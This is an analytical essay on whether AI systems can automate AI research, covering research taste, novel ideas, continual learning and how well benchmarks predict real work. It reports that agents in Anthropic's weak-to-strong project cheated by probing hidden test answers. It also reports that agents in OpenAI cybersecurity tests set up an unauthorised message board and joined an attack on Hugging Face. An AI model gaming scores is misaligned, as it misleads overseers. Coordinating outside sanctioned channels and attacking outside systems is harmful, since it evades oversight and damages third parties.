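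That is only modest support for Anthropic's view, because with four tasks neither drop was statistically significant, and the true rates of improvement could differ a good deal. In almost every run, the models built their own tests to replace the missing score. Opus 4.5 mostly held out some of its training data as a test, but results on that data often predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden test. Deciding how to measure progress is part of a researcher's judgement, and Opus 5.0 seems to have done it more intelligently.

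But Jaffe and Sherburn had chosen the problem, and every experiment returned results within the 40-hour budget. Anthropic's most ambitious example has the same limit. In April 2026 it published results from a group of Claude agents working on an open question in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the question and decided how to score the answers, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

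The evidence makes it hard to argue that AI systems simply lack research taste. On small, well-defined problems, the best models can now direct experiments about as well as good human researchers, or better. This is much weaker evidence about their ability to choose problems. A lab can train a model on the results of thousands of small experiments, but it gets far fewer results on whole research directions, and each takes longer to arrive. Slower progress in choosing problems is therefore plausible, but this doesn't show that progress will stop. Labs may also not have tried very hard yet to improve taste. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that experimental taste may so far have improved as a by-product of more general gains, in which case training for it directly could speed up progress.

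Anthropic also doubts that choosing problems matters as much as sceptics think. It argues that ideas on the scale of the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. An AI system with mediocre ideas about what to study could do a lot of that work. But Jaffe and Sherburn found that the gains on their own benchmark came from tuning and adapting known methods. They found no new methods among the solutions they classified, and they warn that progress could slow if further gains require deeper ideas. Anthropic accepts that more computing power and data might not produce the judgement of a great researcher, as opposed to a competent one.

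Forecasters still have no trend to extrapolate to predict when choosing research problems will be automated. Matt Putz, who worked on METR's update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America. The late-2028 date for superintelligence assumes that AI's ability to choose problems improves as fast as its ability to run experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that if the ability to choose problems improves more slowly, their calculation overstates the pace.

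## Can AI systems produce new research ideas?

People who say that AI systems can't have new research ideas may mean that the systems can't combine known ideas usefully, can't invent a new method, or can't start a new line of research. Each claim needs different evidence. A combination is useful if it works better than what people used before. An invention also has to be new to experts who know the literature. A new line of research exists only once other researchers have built on an idea. That usually takes years, and AI systems have hardly been producing ideas long enough for it to happen.

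The transformer is a single idea that meets all of these standards. Researchers at Google built it in 2017 around attention, a technique about three years old at the time that lets a model weigh some parts of its input more heavily than others. They dropped the older machinery for reading text one word at a time. Their design combined known parts in a new way, and the rest of the field adopted it.

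### Proposals on paper

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), experts judged AI-written research proposals to be more original than human ones. Forty-nine researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with text, each wrote one proposal, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. A language model rewrote all the proposals in one style, and 79 researchers then reviewed them without knowing who had written them. On a ten-point scale, the AI proposals averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84.

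The human authors had not submitted their best work. Most came up with a new idea for the study, and on average they ranked it in about the top 43% of their own past ideas. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas the agent generated on each topic were distinct.

A year later, Si, Hashimoto and Yang tested whether the ideas worked (*The Ideation–Execution Gap*, 2025). They paid 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned projects, 24 based on AI ideas and 19 on human ones, which took about 100 hours each. New reviewers then scored the resulting short papers. The average overall score of the AI ideas fell from 5.4 before the work to 3.4 after it, while that of the human ideas fell from 4.6 to 4.0. The larger fall for the AI ideas was statistically significant, but with so few projects, the human ideas' final lead could be due to chance. Experts who had read only the proposals had overrated the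 AI ones, so a high novelty score for a proposal is weak evidence that the idea is good.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, ran a similar blind review with six models newer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though nobody carried out the proposals. They gave agents the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025. Eleven reviewers then rated 96 of the agents' proposals alongside 96 papers that people published in 2026. On a 100-point scale, the proposals scored 4 points lower than the papers on presentation and 20 points lower on expected success. Proposals with no counterpart among the human papers scored lowest on expected success, so they don't look like good directions that people had overlooked.

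This comparison favours the human researchers. Authors rarely publish ideas that fail, so most of the papers' ideas had probably been shown to work, while the proposals were still untested. The reviewers also guessed that AI had produced 86% of the proposals and 39% of the papers, so the review was only partly blind. None of the six models was among the strongest available, which could matter a lot. In *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery in which agents aren't given the form of the answer, GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of 80 cases and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, while none of the seven other agents solved more than 24.

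Models seem to rely heavily on recombination. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, identified four to eight earlier studies behind each of 11,683 published papers, then asked nine models for a new idea based on those studies' titles and abstracts. Between 47% and 64% of each model's ideas started from a need to connect separate pieces of work, compared with 12% of the published ideas. Part of the difference may come from the task, since the prompt asked models to look for gaps across a handful of papers, whereas a researcher may start from a failed experiment or a strange measurement. The result describes what models do by default when they have only titles and abstracts, and doesn't show whether they can invent a method when a problem requires one.

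### Proofs that needed new methods

The clearest evidence that AI systems can produce new ideas comes from mathematics and theoretical computer science. The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002, implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is as hard as solving problems that most experts believe have no fast solution. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the conjecture. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist whose years of work on the conjecture make her unusually well placed to recognise a borrowed idea, said that the proof uses a completely new construction.

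In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The result means that computing the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers, takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows faster than any polynomial as the table gets larger.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also from November, was a collaboration between Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Alpöge guided the approach until, as Mowshowitz quotes him, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A computer can check all three proofs step by step.

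The ideas in Claude's partial result of August are easier to trace, because people left every mathematical choice to the model. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, Claude generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about 60 other agents. Mathematicians later condensed the argument, and reviewers looked for gaps.

It is much less clear who deserves credit for another result that Gusev and Bernal Neira describe, because its central approach may have come from other people even if the proof is new and correct. In September, OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents had taken 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed a way to produce such breakdowns with rough forces. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, working with AI agents,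 had extended it to smooth forces for two related systems of equations and posted their proofs the day before OpenAI's announcement. Buckmaster says OpenAI's run began after the company had heard of their progress. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts to its coding agent.

People also posed all these questions. Leslie Valiant opened a line of research in the late 1970s by asking whether VP and VNP differ, and an AI system that can answer that question might not have come up with it. Moshkovitz's judgement is therefore strong evidence that AI can invent a method, but these proofs can't show whether AI can found a field.

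### Agents that run their own experiments

Human researchers also have many bad ideas, and they drop most of them after an experiment. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) let models test their ideas too. The models proposed changes to two training procedures, a program tested each change, and the models saw the results before proposing more.

One task was to improve how a small model learns mathematics. Within ten rounds the best AI recipe reached 69.4% accuracy, just ahead of the 68.8% reached by the best student in a Stanford class that had worked on the same problem. The recipe dropped some standard parts of the training method and used tuned settings. The other task was to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible. The models cut the time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the record on a public leaderboard of human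 solutions was 2.1 minutes. Si and colleagues also tried training a model on the results of its own ideas. This improved its average idea but not its best one, because the model settled on a few changes that were easy to implement.

Anthropic's weak-to-strong project, in which agents recovered 97% of a performance gap and two researchers 23%, also let models learn from their own experiments. A weak model labels training examples, getting some wrong, and a stronger model has to learn from those labels. The score is:

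performance gap recovered = (strong model's score − weak model's score) / (ceiling − weak model's score)

The ceiling is the score the strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. Recovering 23% of the gap would bring the strong model to about 65%, and recovering 97% would bring it to about 79%.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, compares human researchers with AI agents on a task in which models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two members of the team spent seven days tuning four published methods. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Because the two researchers were adjusting existing methods, the comparison doesn't show how well people would have done if they had tried to invent new ones.

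In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers chose the problem and the scoring rule, and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents quickly converged on similar ideas, but their reported score was still almost three times the human score.

Some of the agents' methods combined known techniques. Others surprised the researchers, who had expected several of the directions to fail. One method that Wen and colleagues call "alien" kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best fitted the strong model's internal representation of the data. It recovered 75% of the gap.

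The 97% probably overstates how good the best method was. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they could keep the luckiest run. Some worked out the hidden answers to individual test questions by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected. The best method also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics problems and 47% on coding. The second-best recovered 75% on mathematics but made coding performance worse.

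When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap, which was not the best result. The failure suggests that the agents' methods may not transfer to production systems, but a single attempt with a method that wasn't their best doesn't show that their ideas are useless at scale.

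In an August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods to correct ten faults in AI models, such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users when they are wrong. Twenty-eight safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising their own methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, but the agents could learn from about 150 attempts per fault, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result. In a fairer comparison, agents that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as agents that chose their own direction.

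Without a novelty requirement, the agents mostly refined published techniques, and 98% of their methods for reducing sycophancy used the same technique. For two of the faults, the researchers also tried accepting only methods that a language model judged novel. The winning methods then got higher novelty ratings than the human ideas. In a separate audit, the novel method did much better than the usual one at reducing power-seeking behaviour but worse at reducing sycophancy. The agents can evidently move away from familiar methods when required to, but the results won't necessarily be better.

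### From proofs to training methods

A sceptic can accept the proofs and still doubt that they bear on AI research, because a training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, whereas a theorem with a checked proof holds for numbers of any size. Each training run in the weak-to-strong project took less than two hours, but Chan and colleagues say a frontier training run can take three months or more. In three months, an agent could run about a thousand two-hour experiments one after another.

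The opposite error is also possible, because a method may look worthless until somebody tries it at scale. Suppose a new design has no advantage on a small run, but its advantage grows by a factor of 1.5 with every tenfold increase in computing power. On a run a million times larger, the advantage would be a factor of about 11. An agent that compared designs only at the smallest size would have no reason to keep the new one.

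In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Their tests of important innovations on small models explained less than a tenfold gain. Much of the rest came from improvements whose benefits grow with scale.

An agent could avoid this problem by training a design at several small sizes and checking whether its advantage grows with size. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small experiments, and that better methods may be possible. They acknowledge that researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at the frontier, and they think the existing data can't settle the question.

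Mathematics is also more like AI research than the sceptic suggests. A proof checker can confirm that a step is valid, but not that it helps to prove the theorem. When Claude had 600 initial ideas about the Riemann hypothesis, no program could score them by how close they came to a proof. Claude had to decide which to pursue, as a researcher does before an expensive experiment. The proofs therefore make it hard to argue that current AI systems can invent only when every attempt gets an immediate score. They are weaker evidence that AI can find good training methods, because an experiment on a small model can't confirm that a method works as conclusively as a proof checker can confirm a proof.

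### Small improvements and large ideas

Anthropic argues that most AI progress is incremental. If that is right, much of this dispute is irrelevant. The rare exceptions Anthropic lists include mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each input, and the transformer.

Gusev and Bernal Neira found something similar in theoretical research. They gave agents a subject, papers and tools, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced so many notes, drafts and proofs that the researchers estimated a full review would take months. Much of it looked like the modest advances that make up most scientific careers. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked.

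Counting ideas understates how much the large ones contribute. Many of the small improvements since 2017 have been to transformers. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching to the transformer from the previous design accounted for most of the efficiency gain they could explain. Anthropic concedes that if progress stalls, restarting it might take a new idea, such as a design that replaces the transformer.

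Whether AI systems can produce large new ideas matters more in longer forecasts. Labs can probably keep improving their existing designs for a year or two, so a forecaster who ignores large ideas over that period usually won't be far off. Over a decade, at least one such idea is likely if they keep arriving at the past rate, and anyone forecasting fully automated research has to assume that AI systems could produce it.

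AI systems might be able to find a new research idea without recognising its importance. The inventors of the transformer first tested it on translation, and their best model took three and a half days to train on eight chips. Today's agents could run an experiment of that size and would have kept the design because it beat the previous record. But they could not have learned from a translation score that larger versions would write essays and computer programs.

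## Does automated research need continual learning?

A researcher who spends six months on a new model design learns many things that are left out of the paper, such as which settings make training unstable and why the team dropped an approach that still looks promising. The researcher brings this knowledge to the next project. An AI system that had done the same work would start the next project without it, unless somebody had written it down or trained it into the model.

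Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after training and deployment. Some people think AI systems can't replace researchers without it, however good they become at individual tasks.

### Why deployed models stop learning

A language model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Companies normally stop changing a model's weights once they release it. The model can still learn within a session because it can read the earlier conversation, but the next session starts from the same weights. Chatbots that seem to remember a user are looking up stored notes, as the news site Transformer explained in *Teaching AI to learn* in early 2026.

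Companies can't just keep training the model on each day's work, because new training tends to damage old skills. Researchers described this problem, catastrophic forgetting, in 1989. A toy model shows how it happens. It multiplies each of two weights, a and b, by its own input and adds the results. Both weights start at 2, so when both inputs are 1 the model correctly answers 4. A developer then trains it to answer 3 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Only a affects that answer, so training raises a to 3 and leaves b at 2. When both inputs are 1, the model now answers 3 + 2 = 5 instead of 4.

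The model could have had both skills with a at 3 and b at 1, but training on the new example alone created no pressure to lower b. If the developer mixes the old example back in, training finds values of a and b that work for both examples. This is why companies blend old data with new when they update a model. This is harder for a frontier model, which has more skills than anyone could list.

Another remedy, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound* (2026) treats it as the standard method of its kind. Training then minimises

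error on the new task + λ Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

where wᵢ* is a weight's old value, Fᵢ is its importance for old tasks, and λ sets how strong the penalty is. In the toy model, the penalty would hold a somewhere between 2 and 3, which makes both answers slightly wrong. Protecting old skills makes new ones harder to learn, and researchers call this the stability–plasticity trade-off.

How bad the forgetting is depends on the training. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) reports that models forget less when they learn from their own attempts, as in reinforcement learning, than when they learn from text that other systems or people wrote. *CLaaS* (2026) cites evidence that forgetting also gets worse as language models grow. *Learning on the Job* (2026) points out that even without forgetting, each update would need a new round of evaluation and safety testing.

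### Patel's argument

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case that this gap matters more than a shortage of raw intelligence. He describes spending more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help produce his podcast. He rated them five out of ten at tidying transcripts and picking clips to post, which are short tasks involving only language. His human editors had become very good by noticing what worked and what he liked, but he found no way to give a model that kind of experience.

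Patel compared writing instructions for a model to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, then sending them away and passing written notes to the next. No student would learn to play this way, however good the notes became. He concluded that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, even if companies collected much more data on each job. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar role. Zvi Mowshowitz, replying in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, was less sceptical than Patel on many of these points. Transformer quotes Mowshowitz as saying that models stuck at roughly their current level, with no continual learning, would still be transformational.

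Patel added another argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Labs were paying for practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that this approach made little sense if the labs were close to a system that learned like a person. The spending is weaker evidence than Patel suggests, since a lab might need that training to produce a system good enough to learn on the job.

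Patel later said something similar in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026), which described reinforcement learning as the stage that makes agents competent enough to gain real experience. He described how, by the end of 2027, an AI system might work alongside someone for a week and the underlying model might then absorb what it had learned. He gave no probability for this, and six months earlier he had written that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years.

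Academics who work on the problem agree that the gap exists. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was solving, and absorb the result without overwriting old memories. Richard Sutton goes further and wants agents to learn continuously from their own experience instead of from people. But he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

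Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be an easier problem than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that a satisfying solution would come in 2026. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thought that continued scaling would produce something indistinguishable from human learning, without a new method. If he is right, the substitutes for continual learning should keep getting better as models improve.

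### Measuring the substitutes

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested several substitutes on sequences of related tasks. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database whose tables have cryptic names. An agent that remembers what the names mean needs fewer queries for later questions. Halfway through, the database changes and some of that knowledge becomes wrong.

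Each system ran the tasks twice, once with its past experience and once starting fresh every time. The measure is

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If an agent scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, its gain is 15 of the 60 points it had been missing, or 25%. Measuring the gain this way separates learning from skill the model already had. The table gives the average gain over six kinds of task.

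| How the system carried experience forward | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history kept in context | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| The model's own notes | 18.2% | 7.8% |
| Automatic retrieval of stored memories | – | 20.2% |
| A "playbook" updated after each task | – | 8.6% |
| Coding agent that summarises long sessions | 23.9% | 14.6% |

Small differences in the table don't mean much. The margins of error run from about 3 to 9 points, and Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard lists GPT-5.4's gain from notes as 15.6%, twice the figure in the paper. The benchmark has no human results yet, so it is also hard to say whether 25% is poor. A new employee might gain 30% or 90% on the same tasks. The leaderboard has no models newer than Claude Opus 4.7, so it can't show whether the gains are rising.

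### Longer context

Keeping the whole history in the model's context, the text it can read at once, preserves the most information, including the reasons behind decisions. In his 2026 essay, Patel gives the optimistic case that if an employee needs six months to become useful, a long enough context could hold those six months of experience.

Patel doubts that this can scale, because models store far more information about each token (a fragment of text) in context than they keep from each token they train on. For Llama 3 70B, an older open model from Meta, he puts the stored data at 320 kilobytes per token. A session of a million tokens would then need 320 gigabytes for one user, more than twice the 140 gigabytes needed for the model's weights. Newer designs can compress this data, and Patel doesn't think memory design is the fundamental obstacle. Performance can also drop when a session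 runs longer than those the model trained on.

### Notes and memory files

Notes take up little space and can outlast the model that wrote them. In *Learning on the Job*, agents stored short written lessons from earlier tasks, and two models then swapped their collections. Mistral Large's success rate on a single attempt was 22 percentage points higher with Claude Sonnet 5's lessons than with no memory, and Sonnet's rose by about 7 points with Mistral Large's lessons. A lab that replaces its models every few months could pass on lessons this way without retraining.

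But a summary may leave out something that matters later. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often undid an improvement they had worked out together, because its summary of the session had left out the reason for the change. A research agent with a similar gap in its summary could retry a method that had already failed.

Notes can also be wrong or out of date. Asawa and colleagues found that agents often kept mistaken early conclusions even after feedback showed their answers were wrong. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) adds that an agent must decide which tasks each written skill suits, and *Do Agent Optimizers Compound* examines edits to an agent's instructions and tools that break tasks it could already do. Written memory therefore has a version of catastrophic forgetting. However, a developer can read a bad note and delete it, which isn't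 possible with a bad weight.

Models seem to be getting better at using notes. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that access to memory files improved Claude Fable 5's play in the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. This comparison covers one game and two models, but the result is what we would expect if Lambert is right.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to office work. Each of its 120 tasks is a series of five assignments in one job, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. Agents keep their notes throughout, but their weights don't change. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second try. An agent that passed each assignment 75% of the time and learned nothing would complete about 24% of the tasks, so this result is weaker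 evidence for Patel than it may seem. To isolate the effect of learning, the researchers would need to compare these results with a run that wiped the agent's notes before each task.

### Retrieval

Retrieval keeps records outside the context and fetches the ones that seem relevant. The store can hold a lab's entire archive in its original wording. In *Continual Learning Bench*, GPT-5.4 gained about as much from fetching ten memories at a time as from keeping its whole history in context, at almost the same cost. Retrieval may do worse when the useful record doesn't resemble the current problem. An agent designing a new optimiser may never look up an old failure in data processing, even if that failure had the same cause as the current problem.

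### Teams with shared records

A group of agents can keep a project going after any one of them runs out of context. In the research runs by Gusev and Bernal Neira, a fresh agent reviewed every result. Having no memory may help a reviewer, since an agent that never saw the reasoning behind a mistake is less likely to repeat it.

Agents have also coordinated without anyone planning it. During OpenAI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, agents turned an outside service into an unauthorised message board. Investigators counted about 1,200 agents on it over six days, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident was a serious security failure, but it also suggests that a large group of agents can coordinate for days using only shared text.

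No single agent in such a group understands the whole project. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run produced about 130 billion tokens, enough to fill a million-token context 130,000 times. Each agent could read only a tiny part of that, so the group depended on agents passing the right parts to each other.

### Frequent retraining

Training experience into the weights is the only substitute that could preserve knowledge nobody manages to put into words, but so far it has needed enormous amounts of data. Patel's example is Cursor Tab, a model that suggests edits to programmers and learns from which ones they accept. It gets more than 400 million requests a day, all with the same goal. He knows of no released model that learns different things for different users. One person's sessions don't contain enough data for that.

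One possible solution is on-policy self-distillation. The teacher is a copy of the model with a long session in its context, and the student is the same model without the session. Training pushes the student's predictions towards the teacher's. This method doesn't need a score for the work, so it could apply to tasks that a program can't check. However, the student can learn only what the teacher learned during the session. Asawa and colleagues didn't test any method that changes weights, so the table has no comparable figure.

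### What AI research requires

Patel's argument is weaker for AI research than for most office jobs. He was writing about AI systems that have to learn the habits of thousands of employers, while a lab automating its own research has to teach its models about only one. The lab also controls the weights and can train on its own staff's sessions. Anthropic has promised not to train on the business traffic it retains from Fable 5, but that promise doesn't cover its own research. Most AI research also already leaves a written record in code, logs and messages, and Patel himself expected text summaries to be least fragile in software engineering.

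The TasteVal results support the same conclusion. The models that matched the experts had fixed weights, and they learned everything they needed to know about the problem within one run.

The gap could matter most in choosing research problems, because feedback there is slow and scarce and current training methods are bad at learning from few examples. Longer notes might not help much either if experienced researchers can't explain how they choose problems.

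### Dividing a long project

Ajeya Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that long work is easier to divide than short work, which is a reason to think AI systems could do long projects without learning on the job. Nobody could split an hour of debugging among several people, because each step depends on everything before it. An eight-hour job is a little easier to split. A month-long project usually benefits from a written design and division into separate pieces, and a project that takes years of labour nearly always has to be broken up.

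If most large projects are collections of tasks that take a week or two, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Some agents would manage the project by dividing up the work, and others would do the tasks and record what they had done. Agents can keep much better records than human teams do because they are cheap to run and don't tire of the work. Redwood Research also expects fairly simple improvements in the software around models to make the models considerably more useful, because it saw how much that software helped on very large tasks.

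Cotra thinks dividing long projects into smaller tasks "probably won't fully work". People on a project benefit from an intuitive sense of the whole that their task lists don't capture. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that people without that sense could finish it might take two months. A mathematician who spends a year on one conjecture may have a task that can't be divided at all.

The two-month figure limits how much time could be saved by dividing the project. If the time horizon is 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it reaches two working months in about 11 months and six working months in about 17. Dividing the project would therefore bring the date forward by only about six months. The saving could be smaller, because no program can score a project plan and models do worse on work that a program can't score. But Cotra's example requires a perfect division at the start.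 Agents that could revise the plan as results came in might manage with a much rougher plan.

### What to watch for

A lab could test this by giving agents a research project lasting several months, then replacing them all halfway through with new agents that had only the project's records. If the new agents repeated old failures or took weeks to recover the earlier pace, that would be evidence that the lack of continual learning is a bottleneck. The evidence would be stronger if newer models with much longer time horizons did no better at taking over. If the bottleneck is real, labs might also keep people on projects mainly because they remember what happened, long after AI had taken over the coding and experiments.

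The lack of continual learning would look less like a bottleneck if newer models with fixed weights made larger gains on *Continual Learning Bench*, especially if those gains kept growing over hundreds of tasks instead of levelling off after a few dozen. It would also look less like one if agents finished a project of six months or more by relying on their own records, without anyone reminding them what they had tried.

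A lab might instead train a model on its project's history and find that it does far better than an identical model given only the notes. Patel would then be right that notes are not enough, but the lab would also have found a way past the bottleneck.

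## Do benchmark gains carry over to real research work?

By November 2026, the best agents could do about half of METR's week-long tasks. Forecasters can use that result to predict when AI research will be automated only if agents are improving similarly at real research work. METR has never assumed that they are. Kwa and colleagues began their paper on time horizons by admitting that "the real-world meaning of benchmark performance remains unclear", and METR's trials with programmers soon showed that benchmarks can be misleading.

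### METR's developer trials

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 tasks from those projects, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which averaged about two hours each. For each task, METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

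The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% time horizon of about an hour on METR's benchmark, so it was reasonable to expect some help with two-hour jobs. When METR later had the same model attempt 18 such tasks on its own, its code passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to use without further work.

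Those models are long out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer ones probably speed developers up, although METR's follow-up trial couldn't measure by how much. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but both margins of error included no change. The true savings were probably larger, since some developers refused to take part or withheld certain tasks because they expected AI to speed up that work.

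This kind of selection can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer's tasks are all equally long, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves a quarter of the developer's time. But if the developer keeps every task that AI would help with out of the trial, the trial would show no saving.

Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which makes time per task a poor measure. If a developer supervises four agents on four two-hour tasks and finishes them all in two hours, the measured time per task is still two hours, even though the developer has done four times as much work.

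### What benchmark tasks leave out

METR's tasks have to make sense to a person or agent who has never seen them before, while most research work depends on knowledge of a particular codebase and of what colleagues are doing. To get a rough idea of how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues gave contractors a few coding jobs from METR's own projects. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A "five-hour task" on METR's scale may therefore take an hour or less for someone who already knows the project.

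Automatic scoring also makes benchmark tasks easier. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but a colleague also cares whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the project. In March 2026 METR reported that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark.

Other differences between benchmarks and real research are harder to measure. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as irreversible mistakes or a situation that changes while the agent is working. Agents did worse on the messier tasks but improved at about the same rate on them as on the cleaner ones. This may not hold for real research, because no task scored above 8 out of 16, and the researchers thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

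Labs may also be training models specifically to do well on benchmarks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original chart relied on about 14 tasks in the 1.5-to-3.5-hour range. Most were security puzzles or machine-learning engineering, and labs can buy training material for both. METR has since added many more tasks, which makes its benchmark harder to train for, but labs have commercial reasons to train on software tasks whether or not METR uses them.

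### Agents at OpenAI and Google

Two frontier labs have published figures on their own researchers' work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in September that agents in the company's research organisation ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, the agents' total was lower than the humans'. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

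OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. In January, code for research and infrastructure made up the largest share. By August, agents were producing more of every type, notably technical help and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the output. This measure somewhat understates planning, since a decision about which project to drop may take one paragraph and the code for a project thousands of lines. But OpenAI also reported that people still set research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

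Agents often needed help with the work they were given. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

A second report in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), counted only tasks that agents finished without help. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks. By then, agents were running for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher per day.

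These averages cover very different kinds of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives unassisted success rates of 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. The researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticised agents' research judgement. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

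In September, OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The human direction was important, judging by success rates a month later, when agents working alone still failed at about two thirds of the tasks that would take a person half a day to a day.

The success rates are estimates. For its September report, OpenAI had an AI system judge whether each session had succeeded, and left out sessions whose outcome was unclear, which probably excludes a lot of open-ended work. The figures also cover only tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and people tend to delegate what they expect an agent to manage. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegated between March and October, so some of the improvement could come from choosing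 more suitable tasks. But researchers who trust their agents more may also give them harder tasks, in which case the figures would understate the improvement.

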